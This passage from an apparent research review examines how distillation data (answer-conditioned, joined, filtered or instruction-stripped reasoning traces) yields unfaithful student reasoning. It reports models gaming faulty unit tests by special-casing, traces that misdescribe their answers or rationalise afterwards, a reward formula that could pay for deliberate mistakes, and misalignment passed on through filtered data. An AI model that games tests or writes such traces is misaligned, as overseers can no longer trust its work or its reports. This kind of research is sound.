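| Neutral | 33.3 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Told to hide the answer | 35.0 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 33.3 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Skeleton first | 40.0 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| Skeleton first, distilled | 44.2 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 65.2 |

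Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that answer-conditioned traces teach a confident, linear style that fails when the student doesn't have the answer.

The comparison can't establish that. The researchers note that the training requests contained no mathematics comparable to competition problems. Fine-tuning a strong reasoning model on 100,000 chat requests could damage its mathematics regardless of who wrote the traces or whether they had seen the answer. The traces analysed for anchoring also averaged under 400 tokens, and a student that learns to write such short traces has less room to work on a hard problem. Separating these causes would require a student trained on the same requests with traces written without the answer, which the table doesn't include.

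Such students do appear in a smaller experiment, which used 16,000 requests and tested open-ended chat. Training on ordinary traces, written without the answer, gave a score of 45.2, and neutral answer-conditioned traces gave 44.0. With a different teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. In the available direct comparisons, the neutral answer-conditioned traces therefore lowered scores by 1.2 and 2.4 points. The skeleton method scored 48.2 and 39.6, better than ordinary traces both times. These chat requests had no single right answer, so the drop could be larger in mathematics.

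The differences between the answer-conditioned methods are easier to interpret because their students all trained on the same kind of requests. The skeleton did better than the neutral prompt in most comparisons. But the distilled version's lead on AIME with Qwen3-8B is about three problems out of 30, and its teacher had trained on additional traces from Qwen3-Max. According to the published formulas, the student in that version also sees the answer during training, which is odd preparation for solving problems without it.

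An answer-conditioned trace can misdescribe the student's situation. One trace about fans of women footballers, generated with the neutral prompt, includes the claim that its thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". A student that learned to write such sentences would be referring to a response it had never received.

### The answer or the request to reach it

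*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the control that the AIME comparison lacks. One model wrote two sets of traces for the same problems, one without the answer and one with the answer in the prompt and a request to reach it. Both sets went through the same filter for correct final answers, and the students were trained in the same way. Students trained on the answer-conditioned traces did sharply worse. The filter could not detect the problem because traces written towards the right answer nearly always reach it.

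The researchers then separated the effect of the answer from that of the instruction and found that the instruction caused the harm. Traces written towards a known answer tended to state it near the start. Within a single set of answer-conditioned traces, the rationalising ones caused most of the harm, an estimated 16.9 percentage points over three training seeds.

This agrees well with the mixture result for informed writers, in which hidden information is harmful only if it changes what the writer produces. A model that sees the answer but still solves the problem may write much the same trace as it would have without the answer, while a model asked to reach that answer is more likely to write a different one. Stating the answer early is also the worst case for the student, as in the short train traces.

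### Self-distillation with a worked solution

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how reasoning text changes when the model writing it has help. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student, and the teacher copy is given extra information. The researchers chose 100 mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between an eighth and half of the time. They had the model answer these under four conditions and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

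| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution in view, the model wrote about a seventh as much and almost stopped expressing doubt. Seeing the answer seems less likely to be the cause, because a model that saw only the final write-up, which contains the answer, still wrote at nearly full length and used nearly as many uncertainty words (second row). The large change came when the model also had a complete earlier trace, which it could condense. The short traces are therefore closer to summaries than to the rationales in STaR, where the model knew the answer but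 had no worked reasoning to follow.

Kim and colleagues next fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other with the full solution in view.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

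The training and all four tests were in mathematics, and every training response was correct, so neither unfamiliar subject matter nor wrong answers can explain the fall in accuracy from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning itself can't explain it either, because training on the model's own unaided traces left accuracy almost unchanged.

They also tried the on-policy kind of self-distillation that Hossain and colleagues study, in which an informed copy of the model supplies token probabilities for the student's own attempts. This lowered the same model's AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40% of its starting value. The two copies' probabilities diverged most where the student began to express doubt. At "Hmm" at the start of a sentence, the divergence was 6.8 times the average. The informed copy assigned a low probability to "Hmm", which trained the student to drop it.

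The effect depends on the task. In chemistry, the same method made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry data contained only six main types of problem, and that the same types appeared in training and testing. A student can learn a fixed routine for each type and does not need to explore. The mathematics tests used problems unlike those in training.

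### Doubt or length

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the missing expressions of uncertainty. But the two training sets also differed in length. Responses were about 12,000 tokens long when written without the solution and 2,000 when written with it. A student trained on short responses learns to write short ones, which give it fewer passes through its layers. That alone could lower its accuracy on hard problems, whether or not the missing text expressed uncertainty.

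To test their explanation, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on final answers, with no solution in view, and penalised the ten words. Each token in a correct response normally gets a positive training signal, but these words got a signal of −0.5 or lower even when the response was correct. The model used the words less and its accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation.

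The experiment shows that discouraging these words can reduce accuracy when no hidden solution is involved. But the responses also became shorter, so it does not separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less. A model that avoids "wait" and "check" may also skip the recalculation that usually follows them. In another run, the researchers capped responses at 4,096 tokens during training, and ordinary reinforcement learning still ended with higher accuracy than self-distillation. However, response lengths differed in that run too, because the self-distilled model wrote less within the cap.

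However, removing words such as "wait" from the training traces lowered the score of Li and colleagues' student model by only about three points. If that result applies here, the words matter mainly because of the reasoning that follows them. A direct test would compare traces of equal length, for example by selecting unaided solutions that happened to be short.

Kim and colleagues also tried to restore the expressions of uncertainty by prompting. They showed the model the solution and told it to solve the problem from scratch and "include as much uncertainty or ambiguity in the explanation". Uncertainty words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, still far below 182.5. When the informed teacher used this prompt in self-distillation, the student did slightly better than without it, but still much worse than before training. Even where the prompt works, it is a poor remedy for unfaithfulness,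 because the model writes "maybe" on instruction while the solution is in its input.

### Why STaR helped and later students got worse

Answer-conditioned traces improved the student in STaR but made the students in the later mathematics experiments worse, partly because the students started at different levels. STaR began with a model that reasoned poorly, and its baseline was training on answers alone. The later students were already strong reasoning models that produced long traces of their own, so they had more reasoning ability to lose. Wang cites a result similar to STaR's for Trace Inversion, a method whose reconstructed traces can be better training data than answers alone and sometimes better than the original traces.

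The share of traces written with the answer in view also matters. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared several recipes across three models. Students got worse when the teacher was given the answer to every question and asked to explain it. They improved when the teacher first tried each question unaided and saw the answer only after failing, either to explain it or to correct its own reasoning. STaR also showed the model the answer only for questions it had failed.

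Those recipes use answer-conditioned traces for exactly the questions that the writer could not solve. If the student is no stronger than the writer, it is also most likely to have to guess on these questions. A student's traces on hard questions could become less faithful while its overall accuracy improved, and an average accuracy score would not reveal this.

### Confident text and a confident model

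None of these experiments tested whether a student's traces were faithful. They measured accuracy, the wording of the text and how predictable its tokens were. Accuracy does not establish whether a trace is faithful. For example, a student that takes too few steps and reports them correctly is faithful even if its answer is wrong.

Kim and colleagues' entropy measurements come closest to answering the question because they allow a comparison between the doubt expressed in a trace and the uncertainty of the model writing it. In unaided traces, entropy at the ten uncertainty words was about 3.5 times the average, so the words tended to appear where the model was uncertain about what to write next. This is weak evidence that the words reflect the model's uncertainty, although a word that opens a sentence may have many alternatives for grammatical reasons alone.

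After self-distillation, the seven-billion-parameter model used fewer uncertainty words, and its average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248. The confident wording therefore at least partly reflected greater certainty about the next token, even though the model had become worse at mathematics. This resembles Ortega and colleagues' imitator, which expects a prize because an informed expert would have found one. For Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched off, however, entropy hardly changed, from 0.100 to 0.099.

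A student can also be certain about the next word without being certain about the answer. For example, it can guess in its first sentence and still write every later word with confidence.

The matched students in the comparison of answer-conditioned and answer-blind traces would allow a proper test of whether answer-conditioned training teaches a student to guess first and justify the guess afterwards. Both kinds of student learned from the same writer, on the same problems and with the same filter. An experimenter could add a professor's opinion to the prompt and check which students follow it without mentioning it, or try to predict each student's final answer from its internal activity before the trace begins. If answer-conditioned training does have this effect, students trained that way should follow the opinion without mentioning it more often, and their answers should be easier to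 predict before the trace begins.

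## Traces joined from separate prompts or written under instructions later removed

The writer of an answer-conditioned trace has more information than the student will. When a developer joins a trace from separate prompts, each part may instead come from a run that was given less information than the student. Hiding information from those runs can make their answers more trustworthy, but nothing is hidden from a student that writes every part in a single run.

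### Sub-questions answered in isolation

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use a method called factored decomposition. A model breaks a question into simpler sub-questions. Separate runs of the model then answer these, and each is deliberately given only its own sub-question. If a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model first writes that answer into it. A last run uses the original question and all the sub-answers to produce the final answer.

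One of their test questions is whether two bands, LostAlone and Guster, had the same number of members. It splits naturally into two questions, one about the number of members in each band, which are answered in separate runs. The prompt for the Guster run doesn't include the comparison, any hint of what the user believes or the answer about LostAlone, so none of these can influence the number it gives.

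The researchers compared this with an ordinary trace and a trace that had the same sub-question format but came from one run. They prompted the model, an Anthropic assistant with the same base as Claude 1.3, and did no training. The table gives averages over four sets of 300 questions.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Sub-questions, one run | Sub-questions, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
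| Sensitivity to cutting the trace short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading cue in the prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The two sensitivity scores measure how much the final answer causally depends on the trace. The sub-question format alone produced most of the rise in sensitivity to mistakes, presumably because the final answer obviously relates to the sub-answers. Resistance to misleading cues improved only when the sub-questions were answered in separate prompts. In one run, the format alone did worse on this measure than an ordinary trace. Resistance to cues is an indirect sign of faithfulness because it reflects how far a cue moved the answers, not whether the traces mentioned the cue.

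A cue can still influence the final answer when sub-questions are answered in isolation. The cue is available to both the run that writes the sub-questions and the last run, which may disregard sub-answers that don't fit it.

Now suppose that a developer joins the parts and trains a student on the result. In the training text, the probability of the sub-answer aᵢ depended only on its sub-question, so it was P(aᵢ | qᵢ). The student gives it the probability

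S(aᵢ | Q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ),

where Q is the original question. A student that knew how the isolated writer would answer each sub-question could ignore everything except qᵢ, and the loss would be lowest if it did. A student that is unsure can do better by using the rest. If half of the training questions about pairs of bands have the answer yes, and the sub-answers are mostly right, two bands in the same trace will have equal numbers more often than chance. A student that has just written "three" for LostAlone and doesn't know about Guster lowers its loss by leaning towards "three" again. It then concludes that the numbers match. The trace appears to contain two separate facts, but the student partly derived one from the other.

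Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not train a student model on joined traces, but their one-run condition is the closest evidence. It suggests that a model can copy the format of reasoning done in separate prompts without the protection that the separation gave.

### Does the student still write "Wait"?

The joined trace for 17 × 24 raises a similar problem. A script with an answer key inserted "Wait" after the wrong total, 398. The student model has no key, and may learn either to detect wrong totals or to write an error and then a correction at a set point in the trace.

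The mix of examples determines how much the loss favours detection. Suppose that a share p of the first attempts in a dataset are wrong, and that "Wait" comes after every wrong attempt and no right one. A student that can't tell them apart does best to write "Wait" with probability p. Learning to tell them apart would save it, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits at that token. The saving is 1 bit if half of the first attempts are wrong and 0.47 bits if 90% are. If all of them are wrong, as in a dataset made only of joined corrections, the saving is zero. The student then has no reason at that position to check anything, although the tokens after "Wait" still reward it for working out that 17 × 4 is 68.

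A simple test is to give the student a correct first attempt, "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408.", and let it continue. If the student detects errors, it should write "Wait" less often here than after an attempt that ends in 398. A student that writes "Wait" on a schedule should do so equally often in both cases, and might even change 408 to a different total, since the second total in its training data always differed from the first.

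The test should also use attempts that the student wrote itself, because von Recum and colleagues found that models express more doubt after correct steps from another model. The right and wrong attempts should be at the same problems, or the student could respond to difficulty instead of error. The experimenter should also examine what follows "Wait", because a student that checks every total and then confirms 408 may be reporting a real check.

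Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (not the self-distillation paper), examined self-corrections that began without any visible error in the trace. On average across four reasoning models, only 24.4% of these self-corrections arose where the reasoning had gone wrong, according to a judge model.

That figure depends on how often the models make mistakes, so it does not by itself show that they doubt on a schedule. If a model's reasoning is wrong 10% of the time, and it doubts 30% of its wrong reasoning and 10% of its right reasoning, then only 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or 25%, of its doubts will be justified, even though it is three times as likely to doubt an error as a correct step. Distinguishing detection from habit requires knowing how often the model doubts both wrong and right reasoning, so the test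 has to include correct attempts.

### What Gemini learned from correction traces

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) published figures in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that can be used to calculate both rates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to solve mathematics problems. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for another solution, without revealing whether the first was right. This request starts the second attempt, in place of "Wait".

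The SCoRe paper reports fine-tuning the model on two kinds of correction. "Genuine revisions" were two-attempt runs in which the model corrected its own error. "Joined pairs" were wrong solutions followed by correct ones from separate samples. The paper also tests each kind with added examples in which both attempts were correct. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the paper's own method.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Share of wrong attempts put right | Share of right attempts spoiled |
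|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Genuine revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Genuine revisions and right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Joined pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Joined pairs and right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training on joined pairs mainly stopped the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones, and hardly improved its ability to correct errors. This is odd, because the second answer differed from the first in every training example. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text changed between attempts and found that fine-tuned models often changed nothing. With right-to-right examples added, no second attempt turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The model had learned to repeat its first answer rather than to detect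 errors or make a correction on every second attempt.

Training on genuine revisions worked no better than training on joined ones. Every revision in that dataset had succeeded, so the model got no practice at leaving correct answers alone, and it changed more than a third of its correct answers to wrong ones. The comparison is not exact, since the researchers ran three rounds of training on genuine revisions and one on joined pairs, but it suggests that correction traces aren't good training data just because they are genuine.

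One of the two causes Kumar and colleagues identify is distribution shift, a difference between the errors in the training data and the errors the student makes. As training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from its original version but worse at correcting its own new attempts. Another Gemini model showed a similar contrast in programming. Training on joined pairs raised its success at repairing programs by an older model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But after this training, its second attempts at its own programs were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than its first, whereas before it they had been 3.0 points more accurate.

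The other cause is "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer immediately and then repeat it, instead of learning to correct its first answer. Both strategies can do equally well on the training problems, but repeating is easier to learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also led to the model repeating its answer, even though it was working on its own errors.

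SCoRe tries to make repetition less attractive. In the first stage, reinforcement learning rewards correct second attempts while a penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds the bonus

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is positive for a successful correction and negative for a spoiled answer. Without it, the gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.6.

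These results measure accuracy, but the bonus could also make reasoning traces less faithful. Under the published formula, two correct attempts earn a total reward of 2, while a wrong attempt followed by a correct one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so a model could in principle earn more by making an error on purpose and then correcting it. This would be the same kind of staged mistake as in the joined 17 × 24 trace, except that the model would learn it from its own samples. There is no sign that Gemini did this, since its first attempts became more accurate.

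Even when a model corrects a wrong answer, it may not have detected the error. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The model's first attempt reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and gave the remainder as 1, when it is 3. The second attempt replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying and got 3, without mentioning 192 or what was wrong with the first answer. The model may have detected the mistake or simply used a different method.

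### What students gain from written reflection

Current reasoning models do most of their checking inside one long trace, without a second request. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this checking in eight such models on five mathematics benchmarks. They marked each answer in a trace and treated everything after the first as reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before or another correct one. Usually, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, as one would expect if reflection were a habit.

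The researchers then varied how much reflection the students saw in training. They cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth answer, and had the model that wrote each trace finish it. All the datasets had the same number of tokens. Averaged over two students trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the most reflection than with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

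So training on written checks improved something other than checking. But these traces could not have taught the students much about correcting errors, because they reached the right answer even when cut off after the first attempt. The study also does not show that the students' checks were unfaithful, since a model that recalculates 408 and gets 408 again has done the check it describes.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, compared traces assembled from separate prompts with long traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, produced unprompted. For the assembled traces, they defined five actions (clarify, decompose, solution step, reflection and answer) and prompted a model for them one at a time, using a stronger model, o1-mini, for the reflections. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set, which had about 200,000 examples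 from the same mathematics problems, filtered for correct answers.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the student scored 48.2% after training on assembled traces and 54.1% after training on unprompted ones. On general questions from MMLU-Pro, which are far from the training material, it scored 18.1% and 32.0% respectively. Reinforcement learning then raised all four scores but slightly widened both gaps, to 52.4% against 59.4% on MATH-500 and 19.2% against 34.6% on MMLU-Pro.

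Yeo and colleagues conclude that models learn better from emergent patterns than from constructed ones. This is plausible, because in an unprompted trace the same model writes the reflections and everything before them, without being told when to reflect. But different teacher models wrote the two sets, and QwQ may have been the better teacher. A cleaner comparison would use QwQ to write the separate parts as well. The experiment measured accuracy but did not test faithfulness.

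Where doubts appear in a trace would matter more if student models learn habits of reasoning rather than facts. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that they do in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, after finding that training only on flawed traces works nearly as well as training on correct ones.

### Training without the instruction

A trace can also come from a single run and still be composite, if the developer deletes the instruction that shaped it. The general technique is context distillation, which Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, set out formally. For a task input x, the teacher sees a long prompt T(x) with instructions and examples, and writes y. The student, at first a copy of the teacher, sees a shorter prompt U(x). Training raises the average of

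log S(f(y) | U(x)),

where f selects the part of the teacher's text that the student should learn. If f keeps only the answer, the student learns to do without the trace. If f keeps everything, it learns to write a trace that the missing instruction called for.

Training a student on outputs written under instructions that are later removed works quite well. On ten kinds of task, a model without instructions scored 9.0 on a measure of word overlap with the correct output. The teacher scored 43.4 with instructions, and the student scored 34.7 without them. The student can absorb an instruction into its parameters when it is the same for every input, because the student doesn't have to guess it as it would a hidden answer.

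Another of their experiments shows that a student can behave correctly without using the information it is supposed to use. The student had to learn that each of four index numbers stood for a classification task. At first, the inputs for each task always came with that task's index. After training, the student scored 68% with the right index and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the type of input and ignoring the index. When the researchers instead paired every type of input with every index, the student scored 70% with the right index and 16% with a wrong one. This second student had learned what the index meant, although its accuracy with the right index was almost the same as the first student's.

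### Citing a policy from memory

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models on safety rules. OpenAI put the relevant policy text into the prompt, had a model write a trace and a response, and removed the policy from the training example. A judge model with access to the policy filtered the examples. OpenAI fine-tuned on those that remained, then applied reinforcement learning with the same judge.

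In a sample trace from o1, the user has encoded a request for an untraceable way to pay for an adult website. The model decodes it, writes "Let's check the policy", reasons that the user wants help breaking the law, and refuses. The model that wrote the training traces could check the policy because it was in the input. o1 writes the phrase without the policy in its input, so it can only be consulting what it remembers.

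A rule that a student model cites from memory is accurate if it matches OpenAI's actual policy, which anyone with the document can check. The citation is faithful only if the remembered rule also helped determine the decision. The student could instead recognise a kind of request it has learned to refuse, decide to refuse, and then produce the rule as a post-hoc rationalisation, and the citation might still be word-perfect.

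Snell and colleagues' index experiment suggests that whether a student learns to use a rule depends on whether it needs the rule to predict the response. If every training request about some topic ends in a refusal, the student can predict the response from the topic alone. A student that works from the rule will do better when similar requests get different responses because of a distinction the policy draws. OpenAI reports that o1 is better than GPT-4o at resisting harmful requests and at avoiding refusals of harmless ones. This is some evidence that o1 draws finer distinctions than topic, but it doesn't show whether the cited rules produced the responses.

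An experimenter could test this more directly by rewriting the recalled rule in the trace so that it permits the request, then checking whether the model complies. That would measure whether the decision causally depends on the rule in the trace, with the usual complication that the model may notice the false rule and correct it. Another direct test would be for OpenAI to train the model on a changed policy. Snell and colleagues overwrote what their student had learned about the indices, so a rule should be replaceable too. If the model's citations changed but its decisions stayed the same, the citations were not guiding the decisions.

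### Told to express no doubt

An instruction can also remove content from a trace. Kim and colleagues added one line to the prompt, telling the model to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps". They then fine-tuned each of five models on its own traces for 800 problems that it solved correctly under this instruction. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model | Before | After |
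|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The largest model's score fell from 24 correct answers out of 30 to 13, although it had written all the training traces itself and every one had ended in a correct answer. The reasoning models also became less likely to question steps that had no visible error.

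Kim and colleagues say that the training traces differed from the models' natural reasoning only in their lack of doubt, but the instruction may also have shortened the traces, and problems that a model can solve without hesitation are probably easier than average. The comparison includes no students trained on 800 ordinary traces. The self-distillation experiments suggest that fine-tuning itself is not the cause, but shorter traces could be.

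The writer was told not to express doubt but could still be uncertain. A trace that omits this uncertainty is less faithful than one that includes it, and the student learns the same confident style without seeing the instruction. Kim and colleagues argue that an unwritten doubt cannot influence later reasoning, because the model continues only from its text. This claim is too strong, because running the layers again over the same text reproduces the same internal activity, and later passes can draw on the doubt from there. The student may therefore still respond to uncertainty that its trace no longer shows. But its lower accuracy and fewer corrections suggest that it stopped doing at least some of the checks that written doubt used to prompt.

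Two further experiments support a connection between expressions of doubt and useful reasoning. When the researchers blocked nine words such as "wait" and "maybe" during use, the accuracy of two reasoning models fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways. When the researchers cut off failed traces from two base models and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of the continuations reached the right answer. Inserted doubts also led to useful reasoning in von Recum and colleagues' experiment. However, the researchers inserted these phrases only into failed attempts and did not check how often they would spoil a correct one, as Gemini's second attempts often did.

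### Honest answers from a prompt that favoured gaming

A deleted instruction can affect a student even when every final answer is what the developer wants. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass was to game it by writing in a special case.

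The researchers generated solutions with a prompt that told the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". The model gamed the tests 28% of the time under this prompt. The researchers sampled ten solutions for each problem, selected honest ones, and used a judge model and manual inspection to remove any remaining gaming, which left 146 examples. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions with their traces.

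The student gamed new problems of the same kind more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, gaming fell. The final answers were honest in both cases, so they alone can't explain the difference.

The content of the traces may explain this. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. Such remarks are a response to the instruction when it is in the prompt, but once it is removed, the student learns to bring up the tests unasked. A model that thinks about passing a faulty test may be more likely to do so.

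One training example was a function to find the largest of three numbers. According to the trace, a test expects 10 where the maximum is 30, so the function will return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests. The program that follows correctly returns the maximum, so the trace misdescribes the teacher's answer. A student that learned to write such a plan and then carried it out would be more faithful than its teacher but would behave worse. Azarbal and colleagues measured how often the students gamed the tests, not whether their traces disclosed it, so it remains unknown whether this happened.

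The effect might instead have come from subtle patterns in the teacher's wording that influence only models of the same origin. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o also gamed more after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed often before training, did so less afterward, but still more than when they were trained with the instruction left in the prompts. Such patterns therefore don't fully explain the effect. The researchers did not train a student on the programs alone, which would show directly how much the traces contributed. They agreed in a reply to a reader that this would be a valuable test.

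Developers can also use the mismatch in the opposite direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up on the same technique, generated responses under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on them as though the prompts had permitted it. This kept models from learning to special-case code, overwrite evaluation functions or flatter users, even when the training signal mistakenly rewarded this.

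## Traces filtered by their answers or edited afterwards

A trace can come from a single run, under the same prompt that the student will see, and still set a misleading example, because a developer may have kept it for the way it ended. Rejection sampling makes this kind of selection. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, used a typical version:

1. The teacher answers each question once, writing a trace and a final answer.
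2. A script extracts the final answer, using set patterns such as "the answer is", and compares it with an answer key.
3. If the two match, the script keeps the trace and takes the question off the list.
4. If they don't match, the teacher tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Questions that still lack a right answer drop out.

With a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the teacher, this produced 283,335 traces for about 311,000 questions. About 97% of those traces answer multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck.

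### Flawed traces with right answers

Some simple arithmetic, with invented figures, shows how much luck matters. Suppose that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer and that flawed reasoning reaches it with probability c. If a share s of the samples reason soundly, the flawed share of the kept traces is

(1 − s)c / [s + (1 − s)c].

If 300 of 1,000 samples on four-option questions contain sound reasoning and 25% of the other 700 reach the right option anyway, a filter that keeps correct answers keeps 300 sound samples and 175 flawed ones. About 37% of the kept traces are flawed. If the questions have open answers and flawed reasoning reaches the right one only 2% of the time, the filter keeps 14 flawed samples, about 4.5% of the kept traces.

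| Samples that reason soundly | Kept traces that are flawed, four options | Kept traces that are flawed, open answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 37% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 83% | 28% |

The hardest questions therefore produce the worst traces, and repeated attempts add more of them to the dataset. A teacher that reasons soundly 5% of the time on a four-option question passes the check 29% of the time. With four attempts, it has a 74% chance of passing at least once, and 83% of the traces that pass are flawed. Removing the options before sampling would help, because the teacher would have to produce the answer instead of picking an option.

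Real flawed reasoning may favour a tempting wrong option or contain two errors that cancel out, so it differs from a random guess. But *Shape of Thought* did find fundamental flaws in some of the correct-answer traces it examined.

### What the kept traces leave out

Each kept trace is a real run of the teacher, so it contains no staged events like those in the joined trace for 17 × 24. As a group, however, the kept traces overstate how reliably the teacher reasons. In the example, 30% of the teacher's samples were sound, compared with 63% of the kept traces when questions had four options and more than 95% when they had open answers.

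Filtering is still a light intervention compared with showing the writer the answer. If a share p of samples passes, the divergence between the kept traces and the unfiltered ones is exactly

log₂(1/p)

bits for the whole trace. That is 1.1 bits in the four-option example and 1.7 bits in the open one. A writer who has seen the answer is under no such limit, and may produce text that it would almost never write unaided.

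Those few bits fall where the trace could go right or wrong. Let V(r) be the chance that a run which has written the text r so far will end up passing. Among the kept traces, the probability of the next token becomes

P(rₜ | Q, r₍<t₎, pass) = P(rₜ | Q, r₍<t₎) · V(r₍≤t₎) / V(r₍<t₎).

Filtering traces by their answers makes tokens that improve the odds of success more common. A student that can work out which tokens those are learns to reason better. But suppose half of the questions can be solved only with algebra and half only with a diagram, and the teacher picks a method at random. The kept traces mostly open with the method that worked. A student that can't tell the two kinds of question apart will still pick at random, but it has learned from traces in which the first choice usually succeeded. Douglas and colleagues' padlock experts misled their imitator in the same way.

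The filter also discards accurate reports of failure. It removes a run that ends "I can't determine the date from this passage" because the run gives no answer that could match the correct one, even if that sentence accurately describes what happened.

Filtering traces by their answers can raise the share of unfaithful ones. Suppose that in half of its runs on a well-known problem, a teacher recalls the answer and writes a derivation around it, and is right 90% of the time. In the other half, it works the problem out and is right 60% of the time. Keeping only the traces with correct answers raises the share of post-hoc rationalisations from 50% to 60%. If recall were less accurate than working the problem out, the filter would lower the share instead. The developer usually doesn't know which is more accurate.

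### Subliminal learning

Filters can also miss properties of the teacher that are unrelated to the question. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described the transfer of a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree and had it produce purely numerical data. A student trained on those numbers named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

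The effect also occurred with reasoning traces. In *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Brodsky describes how the researchers fine-tuned teacher models to misbehave, then had them write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions looked correct, and the researchers filtered them carefully. Students trained on them still gave misaligned responses to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

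Cloud told Brodsky that the effect occurs only when teacher and student derive from the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model. Consistent with this, the researchers proved that if two networks start from the same parameters, a single small training step on the first network's outputs moves the second towards the first, whatever the outputs are about.

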